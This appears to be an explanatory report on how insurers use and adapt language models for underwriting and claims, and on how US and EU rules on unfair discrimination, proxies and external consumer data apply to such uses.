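# Aligning language models for insurance underwriting and claims under fairness regulation

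## Insurance decisions, language models and unfair discrimination

In an insurance contract, a customer pays a premium and the company promises to pay for certain losses. The company cannot know which customers will have losses, so it groups them by their expected claims and sets premiums accordingly. Every insurer therefore discriminates, in the neutral sense of telling cases apart. Insurance law permits this but forbids *unfair discrimination*, which means treating similar risks differently without actuarial justification (support in the expected cost of claims) or using a characteristic that the law prohibits, such as race.

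Much of the sorting depends on text, such as application forms, inspection reports, plumbers' invoices and notes of phone calls. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can process and produce such text, and insurers have begun to use them in both underwriting and claims handling. *Underwriting* is deciding whether to insure an applicant, in which class and on what terms. *Claims handling* is investigating and valuing a policyholder's claim, and paying or denying it. Insurers mostly adapt a model that another company trained, and it is unclear whether this can make the model fair as the law defines fairness.

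### One house, from application to claim

Suppose someone buys a 1950s wood-frame house in an old part of a large city and applies for home insurance. *A consumer's guide to homeowner insurance* (2025), from the Washington State Office of the Insurance Commissioner, lists what the insurer may want to know, including the address, the building materials, the age of the roof, wiring and plumbing, the distance to the nearest hydrant, past insurance and claims, and the applicant's occupation and time with the current employer. Some of this information, such as a credit history, comes from outside sources. Colorado and New York call such data *external consumer data* (ECDIS) when insurers use it to supplement or replace traditional insurance data.

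An underwriter weighs all this against the company's guidelines and accepts the applicant, refuses, or asks for an inspection. State rules limit the choice. In Texas, a company cannot refuse a house just because it is old, though it can charge more for it, according to the Texas Department of Insurance's *Auto and home policy underwriting*. The company can also keep checking for 60 days after issuing the policy, and may then cancel it or change the premium.

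A language model can play three roles in an insurance decision. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state regulators write common standards, names them in a draft questionnaire for examiners, included in the papers of its *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026). A system *supports* when it gives information without suggesting a decision, *augments* when it suggests an answer to a person who decides, and *automates* when it acts without a person. For example, a model that extracts the age of the wiring from a long inspection report supports the decision. If it also suggests "decline", it augments the decision, and if it sends the refusal without human review, it automates the decision.

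After accepting an applicant, an insurer sets a price by adjusting a base rate for territory, construction, rebuilding cost, credit history and past claims. In Washington, the insurer files its rates with the state, whose actuaries check that the data justify them. A language model can affect the price without doing any of this calculation. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a firm that rates insurers' financial strength, told the NAIC working group in August 2026 that insurers who use AI in underwriting usually use it to turn unstructured documents into structured data. If the model turns "pipes replaced in 2015" into "original plumbing", the applicant may pay more even though the filed rates haven't changed.

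Three winters later, there is water under the kitchen floor. Water damage is among the most common reasons for a home claim. According to the Washington State Office of the Insurance Commissioner, policies usually cover a sudden, accidental leak, such as a burst supply line. They usually exclude a gradual leak, even if the owner had no way of knowing about it, and damage that develops over more than a couple of days tends to count as gradual. The same office's *Consider the value of a claim* notes that the insurer doesn't have to send anyone to inspect the damage. If nobody visits, the insurer decides from photographs, receipts, a plumber's note and the owner's account.

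A model could summarise that file for the adjuster, the person who investigates the claim. It could also recommend denial for gradual seepage and draft the letter, or pay or deny the claim with no adjuster at all. Support is harder to distinguish from augmentation here than the definitions imply. A summary that mentions an old stain on the wall but omits the loud bang the owner heard on Tuesday night more or less suggests a decision. Yet the NAIC draft counts only systems that augment or automate as having a direct consumer impact. Imsirovic was stricter and included claim summaries among the uses that need meaningful review, which requires a reviewer with the information, time and authority to question the output.

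Regulators use the term *adverse consumer outcome* for an AI-system decision that harms a consumer in breach of insurance standards, so correctly denying a claim for a slow leak does not count as one. But some companies charge more after a claim, or decline to renew after several, so a mistake in the model's account of this year's leak can affect the customer's premium or renewal next year.

### How a general model becomes an insurance tool

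A language model assigns probabilities to the next word, or piece of a word, given the text so far. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (Ji, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) traces the abilities of current models to training on this simple task with vast collections of text. This stage, called pre-training, sets the model's *weights*, the internal numbers that determine its output. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and give the kind of answer users prefer, but neither stage is tailored to a particular insurer's guidelines.

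Adapting the model to insurance work can take four forms:

- A *prompt* is the written instruction that accompanies each case, for example the company's underwriting guidelines and a request to list anything in the application that conflicts with them.
- With *retrieval*, software looks up relevant documents, such as the water-damage clause in this customer's policy, and adds them to the prompt. The weights stay as they were.
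- *Fine-tuning* is further training on examples chosen for the task, perhaps several thousand old claim files with the decisions adjusters reached. It changes the weights, and DLA Piper, a law firm, in *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), calls it the more expensive and complex option.
- *Preference tuning* is fine-tuning on judgments of which of two outputs is better. Adjusters might compare pairs of draft recommendations, and training then makes the model likelier to produce the kind they picked, either directly or through a learned reward (a score that imitates their judgments).

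The model developer trains the general model and often keeps the weights, selling access over the internet. A software vendor, which can be the insurer itself, builds a product for underwriters or adjusters around that model. The vendor writes the prompts, sets up retrieval and may tune the model. The insurer supplies the guidelines and files, uses the output, and answers to the regulator for the decision. Regulators expect the insurer to keep a written set of controls for its AI systems, called the *AI program* (AIS Program). EIOPA (2026), the EU's insurance supervisor, found that European insurers rely heavily on third parties, either buying finished products or building on pre-trained models.

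The insurer carries the legal responsibility but usually knows the least about how the model was built. It may not even control when the model changes. Imsirovic warned the regulators that a vendor's update can alter a system's behaviour without any action by the insurer, and the NAIC draft has examiners ask whether the company can modify a high-risk model.

### Why the law permits discrimination by risk

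Suppose an insurer in one district pays an average of $900 a year in claims on each wood-frame house and $600 on each masonry house. If it insures equal numbers of both and charges everyone $750, masonry owners have a reason to leave for a competitor who charges them $600. Once they leave, $750 does not cover the claims on the remaining wood-frame houses. This is the practical case for pricing by risk, which the NAIC's *Race and Insurance* calls "permissible and essential". The underlying principle, *actuarial fairness*, is that each premium should match the expected cost of the risk insured. By that standard, it is fair to charge the owner of a wood-frame house $300 more than a masonry owner, but not $500 more.

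The oldest part of the rule against unfair discrimination prohibits violations of this same principle. Chibanda (2022), in *Defining Discrimination in Insurance*, a paper for the Casualty Actuarial Society, quotes the NAIC's model rating law, which prohibits price differences that "fail to reflect equitably the differences in expected losses and expenses". Chibanda's example is an insurer that charges owners of red cars more when the data show no extra cost. The federal and model acts of the 1940s that established the standard did not stop insurers from using race to set rates, and Chibanda observes that some insurers could read the standard as allowing any classification with a demonstrable link to cost.

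Legislators have since banned insurers from using certain characteristics, one by one. According to slides from the NAIC (2024), states bar some rating factors "without regard to actuarial soundness", and the most widely barred are race, religion and national origin. A surcharge for religion that matched the claims data perfectly would satisfy the cost principle but still be illegal in a state that bars religion as a rating factor.

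People who work with the term "unfair discrimination" define it differently. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Discrimination* (2024) describes it as considering factors unrelated to actuarial risk, which leaves out the barred characteristics. The consumer advocate Birnbaum (2020), in *Addressing Systemic Racism in Insurance*, lists the two prohibitions separately. The NAIC page joins them with an "and", so, read literally, a factor would have to be both unjustified by cost and socially or legally unacceptable to count as unfair discrimination. These differences matter a good deal to someone writing instructions for the people who will label a model's outputs as better or worse.

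### Treatment, impact and proxies

*Disparate treatment* is treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic, meaning one on which the law prohibits discrimination. An insurer does this if it refuses the buyer of the old house because of the buyer's religion. A claims system that recommends a fraud check only when the claimant has an Arabic name seems to do it too, although Chibanda includes intent in the definition, and intent is hard to identify in software. The natural check is a *paired test*, which runs the same case twice and changes only a signal of group membership, such as the name.

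*Disparate impact* is a neutral practice that burdens a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. Home insurers rate on the age and value of the house, for instance, and some consumer groups allege that both are strongly correlated with race. The correlation alone does not decide the matter. As Chibanda sets out the legal argument, the person complaining must show that the practice causes the effect. The insurer may answer that the practice is necessary to a legitimate interest. The complainant can still win by showing that another practice would serve that interest without the effect. Actuaries use a separate term, disproportionate impact, for the bare difference in average rates. Running one case twice will not reveal such effects, so a tester needs an *outcome test*, which means comparing real decisions across groups after allowing for legitimate differences in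 risk. (Statisticians have several formal versions of that comparison, and they can conflict.)

*Proxy discrimination* is the use of a permitted variable whose predictive value comes partly from its link to a protected characteristic. Credit-based scores in car insurance are a well-studied possible example. *Understanding Potential Influences of Racial Bias on P&C Insurance* (Bender, Dill and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2007 study of these scores by the US Federal Trade Commission. Using the scores raised the average predicted risk of Black customers by 10% and of Hispanic customers by 4.2%, after controlling for standard factors such as age and driving history. When the Commission built an alternative score that removed the effects of race, ethnicity and income from the modelling, the increases fell only to 8.9% and 3.5%. On those figures, proxying explains about a tenth of the effect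 for Black customers and a sixth for Hispanic customers. The study is old and concerns cars, but it suggests that removing a proxy effect can leave most of a disparity in place.

Definitions of proxy discrimination also differ on whether it has to be deliberate. When Chibanda wrote, the definition used by the main trade association for home and car insurers required intent, as did a draft definition from a national council of state legislators, but the one used by the Center for Economic Justice, Birnbaum's organisation, did not.

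### A justified factor that still burdens a group

These ideas conflict most clearly when insurers set prices by territory. Bender and colleagues give the actuarial case for doing so. Houses in one area tend to date from the same period, and old wiring raises the risk of fire while old pipes rust and leak. Crime, weather and the distance to a fire station also vary by place. An insurer that charges more in an area with higher risks can point to real losses.

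The same authors explain why the extra charge may fall along racial lines. In the 1930s a federal agency coloured "undesirable" neighbourhoods red on its maps, and lenders refused mortgages on the basis of race. Covenants kept Black buyers out of whole districts. In the late 1950s planners routed Interstate 20 through Atlanta to serve, in the mayor's words, as "the boundary between the white and Negro communities". Much of this segregation remains. A 2018 study that Bender and colleagues cite found that 61% of a minority group in Milwaukee, and 32% in Seattle, would have to move for the group's share of each neighbourhood to match its share of the metropolitan area.

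An invented example shows how premiums can match expected claims and still differ by race on average. Say expected claims are $1,200 a year per house in an old territory and $1,000 in a new one, and the insurer charges exactly that. Of 1,000 Black homeowners, 700 live in the old territory and the rest in the new one; of 1,000 white homeowners, 200 live in the old territory and the rest in the new one. Black owners then pay $1,140 on average and white owners $1,040, a gap of $100, even though the insurer did not use race. How large such gaps are in real home premiums is less clear, and Bender and colleagues call for more data.

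The insurer also influences the result by choosing how to draw territories. Bender and colleagues report that territories that follow city or county lines tend to mix racial groups, while those that follow zip codes or coordinates are more likely to have one dominant group. Finer territories may well fit the losses better, so greater actuarial precision can place a heavier burden on one group. Sometimes the insurer can rely less on the address by asking about the cause of the losses. If leaking pipes make the old territory expensive, for example, it could ask about the pipes, and an owner who had replaced them would pay less. Whether that would narrow the racial gap depends on which owners could afford to replace their pipes.

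Actuaries used to be able to consider only whether rates reflected risk. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Practical Application of Bias Measurement and Mitigation Techniques in Insurance Pricing* (2025) describes industry views as widening to include whether rates also fall disproportionately on protected groups. An actuary can at least see the value of a territory factor, test it and change it.

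A language model that processes the old house's file has no such number. The street name, the owner's surname and the state of the pipes are all words in one document, and the model learned most of its associations among them in pre-training, which neither the insurer nor the vendor carried out. Tuning would have to teach the model to use the address as evidence about plumbing but not about race, in cities where the two are often correlated. Someone would also have to choose which definition of unfairness to tune towards. The central question is whether a firm that tunes someone else's model can train it to follow these standards.

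## What insurers use language models for and how they adapt them

Insurers publish little about how their systems work, so most of the evidence comes from calls with investors, joint announcements with suppliers, supervisors' surveys and one analyst's talk to US regulators. This evidence suggests that insurers use language models mainly to extract facts from documents, summarise files and answer customers. They seem to adapt the models mainly through prompts, retrieval and the surrounding software, rather than preference tuning.

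### The underwriting queue at AIG

At an investor day in March 2025, AIG, a large insurer of businesses, presented its language-model underwriting tool alongside its partners Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Palantir, a data-software company (Carrier Management, 2025). Brokers request quotes for their clients by sending AIG *submissions*, which are bundles of documents. AIG's chief digital officer, Claude Wade, said the company could now review every submission from private companies and non-profits without adding underwriters.

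Emerj's *Artificial Intelligence at AIG* reports that the tool, AIG Assist, uses a language model to extract structured data from the documents, whatever their format. The tool then compares each submission with the risk appetite of the relevant business (the kinds of risk AIG wants to insure), ranks the submissions and prepares summaries. Underwriters, who used to take submissions in order of arrival, now start with the ones that seem to fit.

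Extracting data counts as "support" on the regulators' scale. Ranking is harder to classify because it doesn't include a recommendation to accept or decline, but an applicant near the bottom of the list may get a late quote or none. Coverager's *AIG to roll out AIG Assist across Lexington by end of 2025* describes the tool as automating the "first pass of underwriting", which sounds like the top of the scale, although a person still makes the decision.

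The criteria used to rank submissions also matter. AIG's executives described AI agents (systems that work through several steps towards a goal and can use other software) whose tasks extend to estimating the "propensity to bind", or how likely a submission is to end in a policy. That likelihood is not necessarily linked to expected claims. If the ranking uses this estimate, some applicants wait longer for a reason unrelated to their risk.

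The figures AIG reports measure volume and sales, not how often its tool gets details such as a building's age right. Insurance Journal's *AIG's Zaffino* (2026) reports that AIG's chief executive, Peter Zaffino, told analysts in February 2026 that Lexington, the AIG company for risks that ordinary insurers avoid, had passed 370,000 submissions and aimed to reach 500,000 by 2030. Coverager's *AIG AI* adds that Lexington's submissions rose 26% in a year, and that the share of submissions ending in a policy improved by 35% in its middle-market property business.

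Zaffino also said that AIG had absorbed the extra submissions "without additional human capital resources". If underwriters' total hours stay the same while submissions rise by 26%, they have about a fifth less time for each one. The tool may well save them more reading time than that, but they also have less time to notice its mistakes.

AIG's next step would move the tool up the regulators' scale. In 2026 Zaffino said that agents could review and challenge underwriting work and "eventually recommend", as Reinsurance News reported. He added that agents could run alone for less than an hour when AIG began with Claude 2.0 and can now run for up to 30 hours. Nearly all of these statements were made to investors, and most came from Zaffino. *AIG Executive Chair and Former CEO Zaffino Set to Exit for Palantir* (Hemenway, 2026) reports his planned move to Palantir, which is an AIG supplier.

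### Claims at Allianz, calls at Allstate, emails at Travelers

Allianz, the German insurer, has announced a partnership with Anthropic that puts Claude models on an internal platform for all its employees. They are also developing agents to handle the steps from intake documents to claims processing, in areas such as motor and health insurance. Allianz employees take over "especially in sensitive or very complex cases". That wording leaves room for automation, with an agent finishing a simple case alone.

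Allianz already automates some small claims. Its Australian company uses AI for claims about food spoiled in a power cut, and a German one can pay pet insurance invoices within four hours. It is unclear from Allianz's announcement whether a language model does this work. Spoiled food is a sensible place to start because the sums are small, there are few facts to dispute, and the insurer can easily correct a mistake. A leak under a kitchen floor is much harder to assess because the outcome depends on how long the water had been there.

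We can mostly only guess how the models are adapted. Allianz mentions the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect a model to outside data and software, which works much like retrieval. It also refers to models "built to address the unique insurance requirements", which could mean anything from a careful prompt to further training. The partners say their systems will log every decision, rationale and data source.

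Allstate sells car and home insurance to consumers, so its plans are more relevant to the buyer of the old house. Its system is ALLIE, or Allstate's Large Language Intelligent Ecosystem. In August 2026, chief executive Tom Wilson said that ALLIE was not completely built or deployed (Hemenway, 2026, *Allstate Introduces Large Language Model, ALLIE*). He hoped it would cut expenses and make pricing and claims more accurate. Allstate already uses about 250 other analytical models to support or make decisions.

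Allstate's intended uses for its AI assistant, ALLIE, include customer engagement, claims processing and direct policy sales in three states, according to Coverager's *Allstate, ALLIE and the beast*. By November, Wilson had told investors that ALLIE had expanded to handle "millions of service calls", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Allstate's AI assistant ALLIE is scaling to millions of calls* (2026). A customer service agent called Ask Allstate is already live. A personal assistant should follow early in 2027, and Hemenway (2026), in *Allstate's AI Ecosystem to Include a Personal Agentic Assistant for Customers*, reports that it will also provide context on the customer's coverage needs. This advice can affect whether a claim is covered years later, even though it is neither underwriting nor claims handling. If the assistant suggests extra water cover to one homeowner but not another, only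 the first may have that cover when they need to claim.

Wilson also said that Allstate uses only internal language models. "Internal" might mean that Allstate trained the models, or that it runs another company's models on its own systems. The difference matters for tuning because a company that holds a model's weights can train it however it likes, while one that rents access can tune it only in the ways the supplier allows.

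Travelers, a US property and casualty insurer, has given the clearest account of how an insurer adapted a language model, though the account is old. *How Travelers Insurance classified emails with Amazon Bedrock and prompt engineering*, by Knight, Reynolds and Lee, describes a system that sorts service requests from agents and customers. Software combines the text of each email and any PDF attachment, and Claude assigns the result to one of 13 categories, such as an address change or a coverage adjustment. The prompt contains a definition of each category, examples, and key phrases that the team worked out with business experts. The team measured accuracy on more than 4,000 labelled emails.

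Accuracy was 68% before the team worked on the prompt and 91% afterwards. Better instructions don't account for the whole gain, because the team also condensed the categories, which makes the task easier. The team considered fine-tuning, but the cloud service did not offer it for Claude at the time, and prompting already worked well, so any further gain would have had to justify the cost. The models, Claude 2 and a smaller one from the same family, are several generations old. Current models need less adaptation, which probably makes fine-tuning even harder to justify on accuracy alone.

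Travelers receives millions of emails a year, and an error rate of 9% means 90,000 misfiled emails in every million. Most of these errors are probably harmless, but a misfiled request for more coverage could matter if a loss occurs before anyone handles it. Knight and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so readers can't tell whether the system misfiles emails in imperfect English more often than others.

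### Who tunes, and who tests for fairness

An insurer may also acquire a language model inside software that it already uses. Verisk, a data and software company, sells a platform called Mozart that helps insurers compare versions of policy documents. ZenML's *Insurance Policy Review Automation Using Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Prompt Engineering* describes Mozart's AI companion, which combines retrieval and prompts with Claude 3 Sonnet. The companion cut review time from days to minutes, with accuracy above 90% in summaries of changes. Verisk says that generative AI is also live in Xactimate, its software for estimating repair costs, and advertises this as value "without changing how your teams work". A model can therefore enter claims work without anyone at the insurer deciding to adopt one.

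No insurer in these accounts mentions preference tuning, or discloses preference data or instructions given to people who compared outputs. Travelers explains why it didn't use fine-tuning, and the others don't name it as a method. Outsiders can't tell whether insurers and vendors tune models without disclosing it. Some may well do so, since the training examples would come from confidential files and the results might be worth money.

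An insurer that only writes prompts still depends on the developer's preference tuning, but it has not seen the judgments used in that tuning. Few of those judgments are likely to address whether a surcharge for old pipes is fair.

The four insurers say even less about fairness testing, and none reports a paired test or an outcome test of a language model in these statements. Zaffino mentioned in passing analysis "that's not biased in any way", but cited no test to support this. Allianz promises systems that are "fully traceable and compliant", Travelers reports accuracy, and Wilson's remarks concern cost, growth and service. Staff at CVS Health, which owns a health insurer, have published LangFair, a toolkit for testing language models for bias, but its publication doesn't show how any insurer's model performs on such tests.

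### What supervisors have counted

Four large companies that readily discuss their AI are a poor sample of the industry. EIOPA's *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026), published in February, covers a broader sample of 347 insurers in 25 countries. These insurers account for an estimated 80% of gross written premiums in the EU, according to Iason's *Regulatory/Supervisory Pills* (2026).

In that survey, 65% of insurers already used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content), and another 23% planned to within three years. Most of the users were still at the proof-of-concept stage, testing it on a small scale.

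DLA Piper reports that 64% of the uses were internal and 36% were customer-facing. Internal uses include document analysis, data extraction and decision support, which is the kind of work AIG Assist does. A mistake in this work can still affect a customer's premium, as with the misread plumbing.

The same summary puts the use of retrieval at 38%. Insurers told EIOPA that the main risk was hallucination, meaning plausible but false output. Forty-nine percent of them had an AI policy. *Generative AI EU Market Survey* (Mitton and Smith, 2026) reports that insurers have limited appetite for agents and generally prefer to keep a person in the process.

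US regulators are moving towards more detailed counts of insurers' AI models. Since March 2026, 12 states have been piloting a draft NAIC questionnaire that covers how many AI models a company uses in each area, including marketing, underwriting, claims and customer service. It separates generative and agentic models from generalized linear models, the statistical formulas that actuaries have long used to set rates. This distinction is useful because a company that "uses AI" might have a chatbot or a much older kind of rating formula. But companies' answers will be confidential.

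California has started surveying insurers on how they deploy and govern AI and what part outside vendors play, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026). Replies are due on 30 December 2026, and a public workshop is planned for 15 December. The state's insurance department will use the results to decide whether it needs further safeguards.

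### AM Best's account to US regulators

Edin Imsirovic of the rating firm AM Best hears from many insurers about their systems. When regulators at the NAIC working group pressed him on 13 August 2026 about what companies actually do, he replied that insurers typically say they don't use AI for underwriting or, if they do, that they monitor it. The main use of language models in underwriting is turning unstructured text into data. In claims, the models help adjusters with summaries.

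Imsirovic said that agents remain mostly in early pilots because companies worry about operational and regulatory problems. The deployments he sees have low stakes, such as research assistance or a chatbot for common questions. The insurers' own statements fit this fairly well: Zaffino's agents would "eventually" make recommendations, Allianz was "developing" its claims agents, and ALLIE was still being built in August.

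The pilots may not stay small for long. Imsirovic cited a study by the UK's AI Security Institute and the Bank of England of more than 177,000 tools that developers had built for agents. Over 16 months, the share of usage from tools that change something in an outside system grew from about a quarter to 65%. The number of servers that can execute payments rose from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year. These figures aren't specific to insurance, but insurers also execute payments when they pay claims.

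When Imsirovic asks insurers about governance, they most consistently answer that a human is in the loop. Iowa's commissioner, Doug Ommen, asked him whether companies had begun to put their procedures in writing. Imsirovic said that he has not seen much documentation and that most of what he learns comes through conversation. His view is incomplete, since AM Best has no formal process for collecting such evidence and companies choose what to volunteer. But because AM Best rates them, companies also have a reason to sound well organised, which if anything makes the shortage of documentation more significant.

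Imsirovic thinks a case in which a person challenged the result, changed it or stopped the process would be good evidence of human oversight. Coverager's *7 Takeaways from the Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group*, an account of the session by a company that sells software for claims letters, argues that if every review ends in approval, the review may be "little more than a procedural click".

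Imsirovic said companies struggle most with how they organise work around the tool. After a successful pilot, more people start using it, and the company realises only later that nobody redesigned the process. Fifty adjusters may end up using claims summaries they have no time to check, when in the pilot one experienced adjuster checked them line by line.

He also warned that approving a model may not be the same as approving its deployment. In tests of multistep cyberattacks, the UK institute raised a model's computing budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), and performance improved by 59% with no further training. An insurer could likewise change the risk considerably by giving the same model more time, better tools or wider permissions.

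### How to describe a use

Before looking up rules or designing tests, the insurer should write a page about each use of a language model, rather than one page per model, because the same model might answer questions about office hours and summarise contested claims. The summary of the kitchen leak is an example of one use.

1. **Task.** Describe the job in one sentence, with the line of business and the place: "Summarise the file of a home water-damage claim in Washington for the adjuster." A label such as "claims AI" is too vague to test.
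2. **Inputs.** List everything that reaches the model, including whatever retrieval adds and any external consumer data. Include what the task doesn't need. The plumber's note matters to the leak and the claimant's surname doesn't, but if both are in the file, the model processes both.
3. **Output.** Record its form, its length and where it goes next. If the summary stays on file, an underwriter may rely on it at renewal, and that is a second use with its own page.
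4. **Who acts on it.** Name the role, such as "staff adjuster", and note what else that person sees, how much time they have and whether they can overrule the output. If other software acts on it, write that down.
5. **Support, augment or automate.** Judge this from real outputs, not from the product description. Give a few dozen summaries to a colleague who has not seen the files. If the colleague can usually guess the decision from the tone, the system is suggesting one, and the insurer should treat it as augmentation.
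6. **Adaptation.** Record the supplier, the model and its version, then whether anyone used prompts, retrieval, fine-tuning or preference tuning. For tuning, add who chose the examples, who compared the outputs and what instructions they followed. Note the tools and permissions too. If the vendor won't answer, write "unknown", which is not the same as "none".

The page needs a date and an owner, who should revise it when the vendor updates the model, someone rewrites the prompt or a new team starts using the output. To decide which uses to examine first, an insurer with dozens of them can apply the five factors that Imsirovic gave the regulators: how important the decision is, how much the system does on its own, whether the company can explain a result, how quickly the system can change, and how far the company depends on a third party.

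The page for AIG Assist can be only partly filled in from public statements. The task, the inputs and the output are reasonably clear, and an underwriter acts on the result. Whether the ranking counts as support or augmentation is debatable. The adaptation entry would name two suppliers and list both kinds of tuning as "unknown".

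## Finding the rules that apply to a given use

No single law governs language models in insurance. In the United States, each state regulates the insurance sold there, and in the European Union, an AI law applies on top of older insurance and equality rules. The page describing a use already contains most of the facts that determine which rules apply.

The rules differ in legal force. Statutes bind insurers, and so do regulations that an agency makes under power granted by statute. Bulletins and circular letters are weaker. They explain how a regulator interprets existing law. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *DRAFT Proposed Revised Bulletin No. B-10.001* describes the regulator's bulletins as interpretations or statements of policy that create no binding norms. An insurer that skips a step in a bulletin hasn't necessarily broken any law. But the regulator that wrote the bulletin also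 examines the insurer, and may ask how the company knows its decisions are lawful.

### From the use to the rules

An insurer can find the rules for one use in six steps:

1. Start with the place. What usually counts is where the customer lives or the house stands, not where the insurer has its offices or the vendor its servers. A tool for customers in ten states needs ten answers.
2. Write down the ordinary insurance law of that place, including its bans on unfair discrimination, its standards for settling claims and, if the output can affect a price, its rating law. These apply whatever tool the insurer uses, and in many places they are the main rules.
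3. Check the line of business. Colorado's detailed regulation covers life, car and health insurance but not home insurance.
4. Check the function. New York's circular letter applies to underwriting and pricing, so a summary of a claim falls outside it.
5. Compare the model's inputs and output with the definitions. Some rules apply only if the insurer uses external consumer data, and others only if the system does more than summarise.
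6. For each rule that is left, record whether it binds, whether it is in force yet, and the date of the check. Several of the rules below changed in 2026.

### The NAIC Model Bulletin

Most states that have issued guidance on AI in insurance have used the NAIC's model bulletin, with few or no changes. The NAIC adopted it in December 2023 but cannot make law, so the bulletin applies only where a state's regulator issues it. Gaul and Potesky (2024), in *What's In NYDFS Guidance On Use Of AI In Insurance*, counted 13 jurisdictions that had issued it by August 2024. As of 1 May 2026, the NAIC (2026) listed 24 states and the District of Columbia. It listed California, Colorado, New York and Texas separately as having their own guidance or regulations. The other 22 states, including Florida and Ohio, are in neither group, but their ordinary insurance law still applies to decisions that involve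 a model.

The Connecticut Insurance Department's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2024) is one state's version of the bulletin. Much of it restates Connecticut law, which already prohibits unfair claim settlement practices and unfairly discriminatory rates. The rating laws apply however an insurer developed a rate. The main addition is that the department expects every insurer to keep a written AI program for systems that "make or support" decisions about regulated insurance practices. The program should cover every stage from product design and marketing to claims and fraud detection.

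The bulletin covers language models. Its definition of an AI system includes machines that influence decisions by generating predictions, recommendations or content, including text, and it defines generative AI separately. Washington has adopted the bulletin, so a summary of the kitchen leak belongs in a Washington insurer's AI program because it supports a claims decision. The insurer can apply lighter controls to uses with less potential for harm.

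The bulletin's detailed guidelines on inventories and on documenting a model's development apply only to "predictive models", which it defines as the mining of historic data to identify patterns and predict outcomes. A language model that scores a claim for fraud fits this definition well. One that summarises a plumber's note fits it poorly, so an insurer could argue that it need not be in the inventory. The insurer would gain little, because the general guidelines on testing, governance and third parties still apply to the summariser as an AI system.

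Connecticut has gone further than the model text. Insurers based in the state must certify each year that they comply, or describe how they comply by other means. Rodriguez (2026) reported on 4 December, in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, that the state now wants insurers to test AI systems continuously and to have ways of halting unauthorised AI actions. The second requirement seems to be aimed at agents, because a system that only writes summaries takes few actions to halt. The proposal is not yet binding, and its eventual force will depend on whether Connecticut adopts it as a regulation or as another bulletin.

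### Colorado's statute and regulation

Colorado has gone furthest in writing binding rules for insurers' use of data and models. The Colorado General Assembly's statute *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021) prohibits insurers from unfairly discriminating in any insurance practice because of race, colour, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity or gender expression. It also prohibits them from using external consumer data, algorithms or predictive models in a way that unfairly discriminates on these grounds, under rules that the insurance commissioner writes for each type of insurance. The statute exempts title insurance, surety bonds and insurers of certain commercial customers.

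The first prohibition does not depend on any technology or on further rules. It therefore applies to a home insurer's language model just as it applies to a human underwriter, even though Colorado has no detailed regulation for home insurance.

The detailed rules are in the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1 Governance and Risk Management Framework Requirements*. The original regulation of November 2023 covered only life insurers. The amended version, in force since 15 October 2025, also covers private car insurers and health benefit plans. It applies to insurers that use external consumer data, or algorithms and predictive models that use such data, in any insurance practice. Under the statute, insurance practices include marketing, underwriting, pricing and claims handling.

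This regulation is binding, and an insurer that breaks it risks civil penalties, a cease-and-desist order or the loss of its licence. The insurer needs a governance framework overseen by its board, an inventory of data and models with version control, and processes for choosing vendors and handling complaints. An officer must sign an annual compliance report of at most ten pages. Car and health insurers had to have the full framework ready and file their first annual reports by 1 July 2026. Life insurers have reported every 1 December since 2024.

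The required framework covers fewer characteristics than the statute, since it must detect and correct unfair discrimination only "with respect to race." The testing rules are also unfinished. The regulator published a draft in September 2023 and had not updated it two years later, according to Debevoise's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025). ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* reports that in June 2026 the regulator reissued a bulletin confirming that annual reports need not describe quantitative testing until it adopts the rules. Until then, an insurer can comply fully with the regulation without running a state-prescribed test for discrimination, but the statute's ban still applies to whatever its model does.

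The statute defines an algorithm broadly, as a computational or machine-learning process that informs human decisions in insurance practices. A model that summarises an application surely meets this definition, although the words "language model" do not appear in the regulation. The regulation covers an algorithm only if it uses external consumer data, which is harder to determine.

### Whether free text and pre-training count as external data

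No regulator has ruled on this, so this analysis is interpretation. The regulation defines external consumer data by how the insurer uses it. The term covers data that adds to or replaces the traditional factors, and anything from which an insurer derives "lifestyle indicators". The examples include credit scores, social media habits, locations, purchasing habits, home ownership, educational attainment, court records, and risk scores derived from similar data.

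The definition of external consumer data is not limited to numbers or tables, so an insurer is using such data if retrieval adds an applicant's social media posts to the prompt.

A doctor's letter in a life insurance file is a harder case. Medical history is a traditional factor in life underwriting, so an insurer that uses the letter to learn about the applicant's blood pressure is probably not supplementing the traditional factors. The amended regulation expressly excludes medical records for health plans but not for life insurers, which might imply that they count for life insurers. A simpler explanation is that only health plans needed the exclusion, because federal law stops most of them from setting premiums by medical history, so medical records are not a traditional pricing factor for them.

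But the same letter may mention that the patient rents a room, has lost a job and has taken up rock climbing. If the summary includes these remarks and the underwriter gives them weight, the insurer is arguably using the letter to establish lifestyle indicators. Underwriters could always have done this by hand, but few would have had time to find the remark about the rented room in a 200-page file. A model processes every page, and the more thorough the tool is, the more likely it is to turn a traditional document into a source of non-traditional information.

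Pre-training text is even harder to classify, because some of it links neighbourhoods, surnames and jobs to income and health. It could count as an information source that the insurer uses to supplement its traditional factors, since it came from outside the company, much of it concerned consumers, and it affects the model's output. The regulation also covers third-party risk scores derived from such data, and a model's output could be considered loosely similar to those scores.

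The stronger view seems to be that pre-training data as a whole does not count as external consumer data. Most of the regulation's examples are facts or scores about a particular consumer. General associations in a model's weights are more like what an underwriter learns from a medical textbook, which nobody treats as external consumer data. An insurer must also make sure that its external data is credible, relevant and appropriate for its purpose, which it can hardly do for most of the public internet. And if pre-training counted, almost any use of a language model in an insurance practice would bring the insurer under the regulation. The regulator would probably have mentioned such a large step.

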